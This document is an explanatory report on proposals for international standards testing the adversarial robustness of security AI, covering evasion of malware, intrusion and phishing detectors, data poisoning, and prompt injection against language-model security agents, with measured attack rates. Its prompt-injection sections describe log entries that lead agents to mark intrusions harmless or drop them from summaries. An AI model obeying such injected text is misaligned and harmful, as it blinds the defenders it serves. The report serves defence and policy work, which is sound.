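# International coordination on AI in cybersecurity and common standards for adversarial robustness: what has been proposed

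## What would a global standard for security AI cover, and why do people want one?

Security AI means AI systems that detect, analyse or respond to cyberattacks. Some sort files into malicious and harmless, others monitor network traffic for odd behaviour, and newer ones, built on language models, read alerts and act on them. Attackers want to fool all of these systems, so researchers, governments and companies have proposed that countries test them by common methods. The proposals differ considerably in what they would test and who would do the testing, and many treat security AI as one item in a longer list.

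Suppose a company sells a malware detector in thirty countries. The detector uses a classifier, a program trained on many labelled files, to score each new file and block it if the score is too high. In one country, a government laboratory must test the detector against known malware before any ministry may buy it. Another country sends the vendor a questionnaire about its development practices, and a third has no requirements. Possibly none of the thirty checks what happens when someone who understands the detector gradually rewrites a malicious file until its score is low enough to avoid being blocked.

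The thirty-country product is an illustration, but researchers have beaten real products in this way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records a universal evasion, one trick that works across many files, of the AI malware detector sold by the firm Cylance. It also describes how researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection by training an imitation of it and using what they learned against the real system. Neither demonstration led to attacks in the wild. Still, a flaw like Cylance's in the thirty-country product would expose all thirty countries at once, including the one with the laboratory.

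### Three subjects that proposals run together

Writing on "AI and cybersecurity" tends to mix up three things, which a reader has to separate to know what a proposal would do for the malware detector. The clearest labels for them, Defend, Secure and Thwart, come from *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft that NIST released for comment in December 2025.

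Defend covers AI used for defence, such as the malware detector or a system that picks out the real threats among a security team's alerts. Secure covers protecting AI systems of every kind, such as a model that balances load on a power grid, which an intruder might want to corrupt. Thwart covers AI used by attackers, for instance a language model that writes convincing malicious emails or breaks into a network by itself. The advisory group of ENISA (2025), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, uses almost the same division.

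The three need different tests. Testers of a hacking model measure how far it gets into a network, and a high score means more risk for others. For a detector, they measure how much malware it misses, first ordinary and then deliberately altered.

Defend and Secure overlap, though. A malware detector is both a defensive tool and an AI system that needs protecting, so its resistance to deception falls under both. As a result, a document about the security of AI in general may cover detectors without mentioning them, and may fit them badly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than twenty leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do next. Specifications for rigorous red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses) ranked second among cost-effective measures. The paper focuses mainly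 on protecting the most advanced general-purpose models and the infrastructure around them. Some of that would carry over to a malware detector, but a detector's job is to handle hostile input every day, and a specification for it would have to start there.

### What the tests would be about

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps working correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. It differs from accuracy. A detector might catch 99% of the files in an archive of last year's malware, but miss most of them after attackers make a few changes to them.

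Altering an input in this way, so that a trained system misjudges it, is called evasion. In the textbook example, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Malware is harder to alter because the file still has to run and do its damage. Vassilev and colleagues point out that methods borrowed from images often yield examples that could not exist as working software or real network traffic, though researchers have since built workable ones for Android malware. Real attackers may not need such refined methods. In one study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords), researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. Their creators had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

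Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data or components from which a developer builds the system. For example, the attacker might slip files into the training data so that the finished detector passes anything containing a certain pattern. Prompt injection affects language models. An application typically joins its own instructions to the text it has to process, and the model receives both as one stream. An attacker who can write into that text can hide an instruction there. For example, a log entry that a security agent will read could include an order to ignore a particular machine.

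Any figure for robustness depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and may try. One vendor might report an attack success rate of 2 per cent from tests in which attackers could alter each file only once and never saw a score. A rival might report 30 per cent after giving its testers a full copy of the model and a month to work on it, and the rival may well have the better product. Attackers without a copy can still send inputs and watch the answers, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques of this kind typically fool a classifier with fewer than a thousand queries. A standard that required a success rate without specifying the threat model would therefore produce numbers that nobody could compare.

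### Law, standard, guidance, certificate

Governments can act on such numbers in several ways, and people loosely call most of them "standards". A country can pass a law that forbids the sale of the detector unless the vendor meets certain duties, and punish breaches. A standard is an agreed technical document, which might set out how to attack a detector in a test and how to report the outcome. Firms follow it by choice unless a law or a contract obliges them to. The European Union links the two through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A firm that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding law.

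According to a footnote in the NIST catalogue, the document is voluntary and has no force of law. Voluntary guidance can still become a standard in practice. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients that the draft with the three labels could become a de facto benchmark when regulators, federal agencies or plaintiffs judge whether a company took proper care.

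Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets a standard. The vendor or an outside laboratory may carry it out. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which countries accept each other's test results or certificates.

Thirty countries could adopt an identical standard for malware detectors and still each require their own assessment. They could also recognise one another's certificates without sharing a standard, if each trusted that the others' tests were about as good as its own. A proposal for global coordination may therefore mean a shared vocabulary, test method, pass mark or certificate. Some proposals also call for a new institution. *Securing the AI Frontier* (2025), for example, proposes a global AI-cybersecurity consortium.

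### The case for coordination

The most common argument for a global standard is that attacks and products cross borders but rules don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this argument about AI in general, because developers in one jurisdiction often supply users in another, so harm may fall in a country that had no say over how the system was built. The report adds that incompatible national standards can fragment markets or make safety measures less effective. Closer to security AI, *The CYBER-BRIDGE project* (Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues, 2026) describes European tools for sharing threat information, checking compliance and handling digital evidence, and finds that they rarely work together across member states. The paper presents an EU-funded platform meant to fix this problem, so its authors have reason to stress it. But if the tools work together poorly inside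 a bloc with common cybersecurity laws, they are unlikely to do better outside it.

A shared standard could also reduce the cost of testing. A serious robustness test takes a lot of skilled labour, because testers have to design adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the particular defence being tested. If thirty countries each pay for their own test, they will probably buy thirty shallow ones. One deep test whose results all thirty accept might cost less in total and find more. The savings are hard to estimate, and a country that tests nothing today would save nothing, although it would learn something from the results.

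A standard would also help buyers compare products. A hospital choosing between two detectors has only the vendors' figures, and each vendor can choose the threat model that makes its product look best. Gekker and colleagues want technical standards with measurable security baselines for AI systems and protocols for auditing them. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and auditing and could profit from such standards. They disclose this, and RAND, the research organisation where several co-authors work, had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

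The last argument is that attackers can exploit the weakest rules. In ordinary regulation, the worry is that firms move to wherever the law is laxest. With security AI, the weak point could be a supplier. If a company in a lightly regulated country provides training data for a detector, and someone poisons that data, the damage reaches customers in the strictest countries too. Common rules help against evasion only so far as they lead the vendor to ship a stronger model everywhere, because an attacker can buy the detector in any country and practise on it privately.

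Before most of the current proposals existed, American experts already doubted that a written standard would be enough. In July 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and a Stanford programme on cyber policy brought together people from industry, universities and government. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), explains how flaws in AI systems differ from ordinary software bugs. They arise from the interaction of training data and training algorithm, which makes them hard to predict. Fixing one may require retraining the whole model, which is expensive and reduces performance somewhat, or may be impossible. If a developer keeps updating a model on new data, a flaw may come and go between versions. It is also often unclear what counts as a flaw, since a person wearing sunglasses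 in front of a face-recognition camera may be attacking the system or just shielding their eyes from the sun.

Each of these is a problem for a standard. An auditor of normal software can check whether the vendor has patched a known bug, but a malware detector's flaw may have no patch, and the model certified last month may since have been replaced. Musser and colleagues noted that attacks had so far happened mostly in research settings, and the workshop's participants shied away from sweeping legal changes. They did recommend that governments "move beyond standards-writing" and provide test beds or make audits possible. The advice was for American policymakers, but it applies even more to an international scheme, because a shared document is the easiest thing to agree on.

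### Slow, or wrong everywhere at once

Coordination also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists limits on national sovereignty, less room for regulators to experiment, and long negotiations between countries that want different things. For security AI, the loss of experimentation may be the most serious, because the field has been wrong so often. Vassilev and colleagues recount how researchers repeatedly published defences against evasion after testing them only against weak attacks, and stronger attacks then broke them. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another circumvented thirteen defences. If thirty countries had written one of those defences into a common standard before it was broken, all thirty would have been exposed, and no country would have had a different rule that could reveal the mistake. A common test also lets vendors prepare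 for that test specifically, and attackers can see what it covers.

A narrow standard is less open to this objection. Countries could agree on how to state a threat model and report results, while vendors choose their own defences and each government sets its own pass mark. That would help the hospital compare products, but it would do less for the country that tests nothing.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

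The objection that international standards are too slow became harder to answer during 2026, as AI systems grew much better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI systems can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that two newer models had exceeded even that trend. If the February rate held, the length would double about five times, a roughly thirtyfold increase, during two years of negotiating a standard.

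AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports the results of an attack on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of the target in every completed run, while an older model failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the stronger model's median successful run cost $168. The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no human team was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless expects models of comparable skill to be openly available for download during 2027.

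All this evidence is about AI that attacks. The test was not designed to measure whether a model can fool a malware detector, and the Centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that it did not show that a model could evade a capable security operations team. But AI that attacks also affects security AI, because it adds to defenders' workload. Haigh told organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours and monitor their systems continuously, which few could keep up without handing more of the work to automated tools. The more they hand over, the more an attacker gains by deceiving the tools. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that he hopes for a global agreement on the technology.

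## How are AI security tools attacked, and how is their resistance measured?

Most security AI decides whether a file, network connection, email or log entry is hostile. The attacker chooses this input and can keep changing it until the tool lets it through. How hard that is varies between kinds of tool, and the reported figures vary even more, partly because researchers measure different things.

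### Four tools and how they fail

Many malware classifiers score a program without running it. Some use features that experts chose, such as which system functions the program calls, and others use the raw bytes. In both cases the score depends partly on material that does not affect what the program does, so an attacker can alter that material to lower the score. Classifiers also get worse without any attack, because malware changes from year to year and their training data becomes outdated.

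Network intrusion detectors usually reduce each connection to a list of statistics, such as the number of packets (the small units in which networks carry data), their size and the time between them. Zaro (2026) explains in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* that an intruder controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim's machine answers. The intruder can therefore pace or pad its traffic until it resembles ordinary use. Detectors also fail when an attack is of a kind missing from their training data.

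Phishing filters judge an email's wording, which an attacker can change while keeping the lure. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) collects earlier results, including one in which harmless synonyms cut the accuracy of spam filters by more than 15%. Language models do better as filters, but their errors depend on the language of the email. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model of that year, wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate messages in English and 30.6% in Bangla. The published rates fit a test set of only nine phishing messages and 170 legitimate ones. Nine phishing messages are far too few to rank models by how many they catch, but the difference between about four false alarms in English and 52 in Bangla is large, and it arose without any attack. A standard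 test written only in English would miss this problem.

Language-model agents have a weakness of their own because security teams give them logs and alerts to sort and summarise, and attackers write a good part of those logs. If an intruder tries a username on a login page, for example, the system records it as typed. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that attackers can therefore use the intrusion itself to put a prompt injection in front of the model. Normally they have to plant the text in a document or web page and hope that someone's assistant opens it. If the model obeys the injected text, it may label the intrusion harmless, leave it out of a summary or advise the team to do nothing.

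### Why image-recognition tests carry over badly

Researchers on image recognition have had a common test for years. An attacker may change every pixel in a set of pictures by up to a small fixed amount, and the tester counts how many pictures the classifier still gets right. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a limit of 8/255 of the brightness range for one widely used set of small images, and a public ranking called RobustBench that compares defences using a fixed set of attacks. Using the same method for malware detectors would be convenient.

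The first difficulty is that a limit on the size of a change doesn't mean the same thing for malware as it does for images. A small change to a picture matters because a person would still see the same thing in it. Nobody looks at malware to decide whether it is malware, and an alteration of 100 bytes is no more conspicuous than one of ten. A program that steals passwords still steals them after its author has altered a thousand bytes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument but still counts changed bytes, because the count shows roughly how difficult an attack is and helps in comparing defences.

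An attacker can change any pixel in an image and still have an image, but some changes to a program or network traffic would break the program or make the traffic invalid. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of average packet length, which an attacker cannot change without also changing related figures such as the longest packet. The altered attack must also still work. Someone trying to overwhelm a server cannot evade detection by sending only a few requests, because the server would handle them easily.

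Researchers test detectors in two ways. In a feature-space test, they alter the list of numbers that the detector calculates from a file. In a problem-space test, they alter the file itself. Feature-space tests are quick and need no working malware, but the altered list may describe a program or a connection that could not exist. Zaro found that between 74% and 93% of the altered connection records were arithmetically inconsistent. In some, for instance, the bytes per second no longer equalled the total bytes divided by the duration. When Zaro repeated the experiment with the arithmetic corrected, the results barely changed. The errors therefore mattered little in this experiment, but nobody could have known that without checking, and even a corrected record may not match any real sequence of packets.

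Tests that alter real malware files can also mislead if nobody checks that the files still work. Researchers who altered Android malware used to verify that the app installed and perhaps that it opened. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) ran original and altered apps on a phone and compared their behaviour. Only 28 of 50 apps altered by one earlier attack still behaved as before. That attack had a success rate of 84% against DREBIN, a well-known Android detector from 2014, but the estimate fell to 48% once the apps had to work. Their own attack, which broke far fewer apps, reached an estimated 86% against DREBIN, so the detector was about as weak as the earlier test had suggested, although that test had not established it.

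### Four rates

The detection rate is the share of malicious samples that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless samples that it flags. Both depend on where the operator sets the threshold, and a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. Independent laboratories therefore measure the two together. AV-Comparatives' *Mobile Security Review 2026* (2026) tested nine Android security products on more than 3,000 recent malware samples and, separately, on 500 clean apps.

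Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate, often at 1%, and then compare detection rates. Even 1% is lenient, since it would mean 2,000 false alarms on a computer with 200,000 files. Fixing the rate still matters, because a summary score can be high even when a detector performs poorly at any threshold people would use. Zaro describes a detector tested on a kind of network scan that was not in its training data. It got a high score of 0.949 out of 1 on a common measure that averages over all thresholds, but it caught only a tenth of the scans at a 1% false-positive rate.

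The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that get past the detector. The choice of denominator matters because some attacks would have got through without any disguise. In one test by You and colleagues, a neural network missed 5.1% of one type of attack before they altered anything and 86.5% afterwards. They divide 86.5% by the share the detector originally caught, which gives 91.2%, but either figure could be reported as the attack success rate.

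The robust detection rate is the share of malicious samples that the detector still flags under every change the threat model permits. A file counts only if none of the permitted changes gets it through. If the attack success rate covers just the files that the detector caught in the first place, then:

robust detection rate = detection rate × (1 − attack success rate)

The definition covers every permitted change, but testers can seldom try them all, so the rate they measure is normally an upper limit that a better attack could lower. Occasionally a mathematical solver can search the whole range of permitted changes. Zaro did this for two detectors built from decision trees and established that at least 99.8% of the sampled attacks could not evade detection within that range. Average robustness is a poor substitute for worst-case robustness. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points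 between the two for leading image classifiers tested against several types of change.

### One product, two results

Suppose a detector flags 99 of 100 malicious files, and each attempt to disguise one of those 99 has an independent 5% chance of success. A laboratory whose threat model allows one attempt per file finds an attack success rate of 5%, with about 94 files still caught. A second laboratory that allows ten attempts finds a rate of about 40%, with about 59 files still caught, because a file stays caught only if all ten attempts fail, and the probability of that is 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

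| Attempts allowed per file | Attack success rate | Files still caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 94 |
| 10 | 40% | 59 |
| 40 | 87% | 13 |

Every row describes the same product, and neither laboratory has made a mistake. If two neighbouring countries both set a minimum of 90 files, but one used the first laboratory's report and the other used the second's, the detector would be legal in one country and banned in the other.

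Attempts against real detectors are not independent, which makes the conversion harder. Scano and colleagues measured the earlier Android attack at several limits on how often the attacker could query the detector. Against DREBIN, on a newer collection of apps, it succeeded 10% of the time with ten queries and 31% with forty, close to the 34% that independent attempts would have given. On an older collection, it went from 65% to 84%, where independent attempts would have given more than 98%. Some apps apparently stay caught however many times the attacker tries. A regulator therefore can't use one laboratory's figure for ten attempts to calculate what another would have found with forty. The regulator would need both laboratories to publish the success rate at every query limit, or to agree on one limit beforehand.

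### Malware detectors: Gmail and thirty others

The most realistic recent experiment involved Gmail. Google can't afford to run its most thorough scanners on every attachment, so a small model called Magika identifies each file's type and passes the file to a scanner for that type. Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind attacked Magika instead of the scanners, because a malicious document sent to the wrong scanner has a good chance of getting through. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so the attacker had a complete copy.

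Researchers tested attacks on Magika using 1,130 files covering 113 file types. For seven common formats, where every altered file had to remain valid, changing 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases, and attacks with no limit on changed bytes always succeeded. These rates measure misdirected files, not delivered malware. The team demonstrated delivery only once, by sending a malicious PDF through Gmail to its own account after arranging for Gmail's other checks not to catch it.

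The researchers then tried defences with Google's engineers. Keeping the parameters secret gave only limited protection. An attacker who practised on one lookalike model succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with 90% for an attacker with the real one, but practising on several lookalikes recovered much of the difference. With the defence that Google eventually put into Gmail, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The researchers did not claim to have solved the problem, and said their aim was that Magika should no longer be the weakest part of the system. That is sensible for a security engineer but would be awkward as a standard, because meeting it depends on everything else in the system.

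While that experiment covered one product in depth, *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared thirty Windows malware detectors, all trained on the same programs from 2017 or earlier. The researchers set each detector's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate where its design allowed. The attacker could see only the detector's answers and had up to 500 queries per file. The alterations ranged from negligible changes to several megabytes of added content, and all left the program working. The robustness score, from 0 to 1, averages the detection rate over the size of the permitted alteration. The scores for accuracy and for newer files combine missed malware with false alarms.

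| Detector | Ordinary test files | Files from 2019–2022 | Altered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmberGBDT: decision trees on features chosen by experts | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn: neural network that takes in about 100 kilobytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv: neural network that takes in about 2 megabytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18: image classifier applied to the program as a picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

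A buyer who looked only at the first column would think all four detectors were good. ResNet18 was originally an image classifier, so the method arranges a program's bytes in rows to make a greyscale image. Neighbouring rows may be unrelated, and even the weakest attacks in the benchmark defeated ResNet18.

BBDnn's score may overstate its resistance. Ponte and colleagues suggest that it resists these attacks partly because the added content often falls outside the part of the file that the network reads. An adaptive attack that accounted for that limit might do much better. The benchmark also includes detectors with mathematical guarantees against small alterations. These were too slow to attack directly, so the team tested them on files it had prepared to fool other detectors. Most still scored poorly, even though the files were not designed to fool them.

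The overall ranking combines accuracy, durability, robustness and speed with equal weight. When the researchers dropped speed from the formula, one detector rose from 22nd place to fourth. A government that wanted a single score for each product would have to decide how many missed attacks to accept in exchange for a faster scan.

### Intrusion detectors: 99.7% or one in ten

Zaro trained four intrusion detectors on a corrected version of a public dataset of network traffic recorded in 2017, and set each to a 1% false-positive rate. The attacker could adjust 42 of the statistics that describe a connection, typically by no more than a factor of two. Under the strongest evasion method Zaro tried within that limit, the detectors still caught 90.9% to 99.7% of attacks. With a limit of about a factor of five, which Zaro regards as a stress test and not a realistic intruder, the weakest detector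 caught 18.7%.

Zaro had planned to use the altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, since unknown attacks are hard to obtain. As a check, Zaro retrained each detector with one family of attacks left out, then tested it on that family. The average detection rate fell to between 22.8% and 76.2%. One detector caught 88% of an unfamiliar family in one training run and none of it in the other four. A high robustness score is therefore very weak evidence of how a detector will handle a new kind of attack, and a vendor who presented it as good evidence would be misleading customers.

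A similar study from the same year, by You and colleagues, got nearly the opposite result for robustness. Their attacker did not know how the detector worked but could query it and learn from the feedback, and it rebuilt the traffic one packet at a time. Across six types of detector and several datasets, 92.78% of the attacks that the detectors had originally caught got through. Both teams tested a random forest, a common method that combines many decision trees, on versions of the same 2017 traffic. Zaro's still caught 99.7% of the altered attacks, while the one You and colleagues trained let through about 89% of one type of attack and 91% of another.

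The two experiments differ in several ways besides the attacker's powers, including the choice of attacks, the version of the data and the threshold. You and colleagues also allowed larger changes to the original traffic, and judged the realism of the altered traffic by scoring how far its length, timing and speed had drifted. The two papers don't establish which figure is closer to what a company would experience, so reading only one could leave someone with a firm but wrong opinion of random forests.

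### A public competition

Competitions deal with part of this by making everyone use the same data and attacks. In April 2025 an EU research project, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), held one for Android malware detectors. ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* lists three tracks, covering attacks on features, attacks on real apps, and the drift of malware over time. Entrants trained their detectors on a shared dataset, ran the organisers' evaluation code and submitted the results. Detectors had to keep their false-positive rate below 1% to qualify.

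Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) won the competition and describe its rules and their entry in *DeepTrust*. In the first track, the attacker knew which features the detector used, saw its confidence score for every input and could query it any number of times. The limit on how many features the attacker could change rose in steps. The winners' detector passes each app through a series of neural networks trained in deliberately different ways, and only one of them makes the final decision. An attacker who gradually lowers one network's score may find that another network is now making the decision.

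For the track with real apps, Wizwand's *Malware Detection on ELSA-RAMD Track 2*, a listing on a site that collects benchmark results, shows DREBIN's detection rate falling from 77% to 4% under attack. DeepTrust stayed at 78%, while the next-best entry fell from 59% to 36%. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues put DeepTrust's lead over the next-best competitor at up to 217%, which on these figures must mean 2.17 times as many detections rather than 217% more.

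It is harder to say how long the lead will last. The following year, Scano and colleagues published an attack that got past DREBIN 95% of the time within ten queries on the competition's dataset, though that figure includes apps that no longer worked. DeepTrust was not among the research detectors they tested. The precedent from image recognition is discouraging. Talluri reports that when researchers in 2020 ran a stronger set of attacks on more than 50 published defences, the defences did worse than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

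A shared dataset can have faults. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) built a deliberately crude Android detector that looked only at package names, the identifiers that developers give their apps. It did about as well as leading detectors on the same apps, and sometimes better. A high detection rate therefore need not mean that a detector has learned anything about malicious behaviour. Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) found in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* that published robustness tests can also be difficult to rerun.

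### Prompt injection against security agents

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini as a security analyst that had to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. The attacker could only send traffic to the defender's public services, and had no password or access to the logging system. For each combination of task, attack and defence, the researchers generated 200 log entries and added injected text to the 120 that were malicious. GPT-4o mini is a small OpenAI model that was already old when the paper appeared in May 2026, so the results are probably a poor guide to how the best current models would perform.

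With no defence, 26.6% of the injections succeeded on average. The strongest of three simple defences reduced this to 11.8%. Success rates varied widely. Ordering the model to ignore earlier instructions never worked when it was classifying entries, but text that claimed some authority got it to label 68% of the malicious entries harmless. Summaries were the most vulnerable, with one type of injection succeeding in 96% of them without a defence and in 38% with the strongest defence.

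In that worst case, the model left the attack out of the summary, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, but it never called the entry harmless. A tester who counted only that explicit label would have recorded an attack success rate of zero.

Other studies from 2026 give very different figures. *SecureCAI* (2026) reports that attacks on security assistants succeeded 80.4% of the time before the model received special training and 4.3% afterwards. It also reports that filtering suspicious text out of the input lowered accuracy by 15% on average, because a security assistant's legitimate material is full of text that resembles attacks. Other applications seldom have this problem. *NetInjectBench* (2026) covers agents that manage computer networks, where undefended models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. Telling the model to be careful reduced this to about 26%. Restricting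 it to a fixed list of actions reduced it to 5%, though such a restriction could also block changes that staff have approved.

Giving an agent a security task doesn't seem to make it more careful. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection across many kinds of work, attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time on one security task and 36.5% on another, compared with an average of 19.6% across the whole benchmark. That average is based on a language model's judgment of the outcomes, while automatic checks gave 15.4%.

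The scoring method can greatly change the measured success rate of attacks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports that the same records of agents at work gave a rate of 21.7% when an attack succeeded if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, but 1.2% when the agent also had to use it in the way the attacker wanted. The looser rule made agents look dangerous. A separate fault in the test software made them look safe by removing 91% of the injected text before the agent could read it, while still counting each case as an attempted attack. After corrections, a model with a reported attack success rate of 62.8% was found to have resisted every attack.

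Tests also go out of date. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) tested a recent model with no special defence. The model resisted all the cases selected from an existing benchmark, but 17.5% of attacks succeeded on newly generated cases. A defence called CaMeL cut that rate to 2.5%, but the agent then completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With a defence called PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. Most security teams would choose PromptArmor, but a test that reported only attack success would rank it below CaMeL.

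## Can a robustness test become a pass mark?

A government that wants to keep weak security AI off its market needs a requirement that a vendor can fail. Robustness scores are awkward to use for this because they change with the attacker's query limit, the dataset and the scoring rule, so most existing documents ask vendors for something other than a score.

### Process, method and score

A process standard sets out how an organisation should work. The maker of a malware detector might have to write down a threat model, control who can edit the training data, and plan what to do when someone evades the detector. An auditor in any country can check this without attacking the detector. Meeting the standard probably helps, but a company that meets it can still sell a detector that is fooled by changing a few bytes in a malicious file.

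A method standard sets out how to run a test, including which files to use, what the attacker knows and may change, and how to count successes. Two laboratories that follow it should get similar figures for the same product, but each buyer or government decides whether the figure is good enough. Such a standard is useful even without a pass mark. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparisons between unlike tests. Its main example is jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to break its own rules. The same problem appears in security AI, where random forests caught 99.7% of altered attacks in one study and about a tenth in another.

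A performance standard sets a minimum score, such as letting at most 5% of altered malware through at a 1% false-positive rate. Only a rule like this lets a regulator ban a detector for being too easy to fool. A performance standard also needs a method standard, because otherwise a vendor could pass by choosing an easier test. Talluri points out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust without specifying how to measure robustness, and that NIST's attack catalogue and risk guidance don't prescribe a concrete test procedure either.

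Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a minimum robustness score in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance led by researchers at China Telecom. The survey covers AI in general, not security AI in particular. They want developers of high-risk systems to run adaptive attacks and stress tests before release, with some tests assuming that the attacker has a full copy of the system and others assuming that the attacker has none. Operators would then log prompt injections and track the attack success rate while the system is in use. Policymakers could use this evidence to set minimum robustness thresholds, have third parties certify products, and require documentation for model updates. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues don't suggest a number for the threshold.

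The same part of the survey reports that defences tuned to fixed attacks often weaken against adaptive or unfamiliar ones. This is a serious problem for the proposal. A threshold based on fixed attacks rewards such tuning. If the threshold uses adaptive attacks instead, each product faces different ones, and 5% may be harder for one vendor to meet than for another. Jiang and colleagues also think no single score can show whether a system will stay reliable when conditions change, and they want continued monitoring alongside any benchmark.

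### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a laboratory makes 300 independent attempts to get altered malware past a detector, and all of them fail. If the true attack success rate is *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. For a rate of 1%, that is about 0.049. A detector with a higher rate would block all 300 attempts less than 5% of the time, so the laboratory can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

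The shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials, because for small rates the formula is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 0.05 when *np* is about three. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a drug study has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it, but warns that a study with no side effects doesn't show that the drug never causes them. It also matters how thoroughly the researchers looked.

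*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same statistics to language models that may produce harmful output. The arithmetic also applies to malware detectors, and the number of tests needed rises quickly as the rate to be ruled out falls.

| True attack success rate | Chance of a clean result in 300 trials | Clean trials needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
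|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 29,956 |

A rate of 0.1% sounds safe, but an attacker who emails 10,000 altered attachments would expect to get ten of them through.

A rule of "no successes in 300" would also fail a detector with a true rate of 0.1% about a quarter of the time. A detector with a rate of 1% would pass one test in twenty on average, so a vendor who could retake the test without limit would eventually get a certificate. Allowing some successes doesn't remove the uncertainty. If 15 of 300 attempts succeed, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and the standard would have to specify whether its limit applies to the measured rate or to the top of that range. Comparing products takes even more attempts. Kaur calculates that a tester needs nearly 3,700 attempts on each of two systems to have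 an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%.

The attempts must also be independent. If the laboratory makes its 300 files by altering 12 malicious programs in 25 ways each, files from the same program will tend to succeed or fail together. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction that Kaur describes makes the 300 files equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. An expert who tries a hundred variations on one file, learning from each, has run only one trial by Kaur's count. If each such trial took a week, 300 of them would take one tester almost six years.

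More trials of the same kind don't help against an attack that the laboratory never tried. Suppose poisoning makes the detector miss any file containing a certain string of characters, and none of the 300 test files contains it. The 1% bound is still correct for files like the ones tested, but an attacker who knows the string will succeed every time. A statistical bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the sample, and a real attacker will look for others.

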